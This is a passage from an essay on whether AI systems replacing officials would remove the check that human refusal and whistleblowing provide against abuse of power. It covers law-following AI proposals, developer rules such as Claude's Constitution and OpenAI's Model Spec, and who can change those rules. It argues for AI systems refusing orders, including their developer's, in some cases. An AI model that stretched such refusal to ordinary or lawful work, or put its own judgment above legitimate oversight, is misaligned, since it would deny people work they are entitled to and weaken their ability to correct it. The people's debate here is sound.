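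The sceptic's reply is strong where the work is routine and the leader can choose replacements. It is much weaker for the cases where refusal worked, because most of those depended on a few senior people or on an organisation the leader could not do without. The sceptic also leaves out the orders that leaders never give because they expect officials to refuse. The number of such orders is unknown, but AI that was almost certain to obey would remove this restraint.

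The evidence on exposure is better. Sassoon's letter and Mark Sandy's testimony both reached people who could act on them. Sandy had signed the first hold on Ukraine's aid himself, so even an official who complies can later be a witness. Exposure rarely undid the harm, but in agencies where officials seldom refuse, replacing them with AI would probably lose more by removing exposure than by removing refusal.

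### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The other reply is that engineers can build AI to refuse illegal orders. In their 2025 article, O'Keefe and colleagues contrast "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might get their principal into trouble, with *law-following AI*, which is loyal to its principal but refuses to break the law. They would start with government work, where a person's fear of punishment is hard to replace.

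The paper illustrates the problem with a prison. To punish a prisoner, a warden forges a doctor's note, which leads the pharmacist to withhold the prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not a "person" under that law. In this example, the state is also protected by immunity, and the medical staff were deceived. The Utrecht experiment suggests that legal liability, the deterrent missing here, matters.

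O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want checks before the harm occurs:

- Regulators would test whether an AI agent follows the law, and the government could deploy it in sensitive roles only if it reached a minimum score.
- Courts could set aside directives that came from an AI system without such constraints.
- The government's own AI agents could refuse to deal with other agents unless those agents had proof that they follow the law.

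Nobody can yet guarantee that a trained system will obey any set of rules, as the article acknowledges. Even a reliable system would need a way to determine what the law requires. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe one approach, in which the AI predicts what a court would decide. This would probably have failed in Slovenia, where the courts accepted the interior ministry's reading of the law for seven years. An AI system that correctly predicted their rulings in 1992 would have deleted the names. A system that predicted the rulings of courts in Nazi Germany would have applied the ordinance on deportees' property.

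The executive could also tell the AI system whose interpretation of the law to follow. Goldsmith's 2004 memo treated the president's interpretation as binding, and an AI system built to do the same would have kept collecting the internet metadata.

A law-following system could still be a stronger check than human staff in one respect. Emil Bove went from one prosecutor to the next until someone agreed to drop the Adams case. If every office had used a copy of the same law-following model, all the copies would probably have refused, and he would have had nobody else to ask. A leader would then have to replace or alter the model, which Schneier and Sanders expect to be much simpler than replacing tens of thousands of people.

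### The developers' rules and who can change them

Some AI companies already publish rules on when their models should refuse. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which says that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation. It asks Claude to regard itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help with such seizures, even if Anthropic makes the request. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, describes this as conscientious objection, which people normally associate with soldiers and doctors.

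The absolute part of the rule forbids helping anyone to seize "unprecedented and illegitimate degrees of absolute societal, military, or economic control", and is meant to apply only in flagrant cases. In all other cases, the model has to weigh legitimacy against other considerations. Those cases would include most of the orders in the historical record, such as cleaning up a register or dropping one prosecution.

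OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) commits the company never to let its models facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, or erode participation in civic processes. Its top-level rules, which customers cannot override, mostly prohibit things, including behaviour that could violate laws. The model follows instructions within those limits. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of the social good, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always follow the rules.

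The companies can change these rules themselves. Anthropic expects to revise its document. The document covers only its general-access models, and Anthropic says some specialised models do not fully fit it. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object that calling such a document a constitution risks hiding who has the power to shape the AI's behaviour.

Governments can also pressure the companies. O'Keefe and colleagues list attempts to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards among their reasons for concern in 2026. A government can avoid a company's rules by running a model that anyone may download. Meta could not have refused when, according to Rozenshtein, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team used its downloadable Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation.

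An AI model has far less protection than an independent office, since its maker can rewrite its rules and its user can switch to another model. Congress could require the government to use only systems that pass a test of whether they follow the law. Rozenshtein warns that a president could veto such a law, read it narrowly or classify the systems it covers. He also suggests an independent inspector general for AI, with technical staff and access to secret systems, though he thinks the agencies might capture that office. A test would be harder to evade if the president could not fire the person who runs it.
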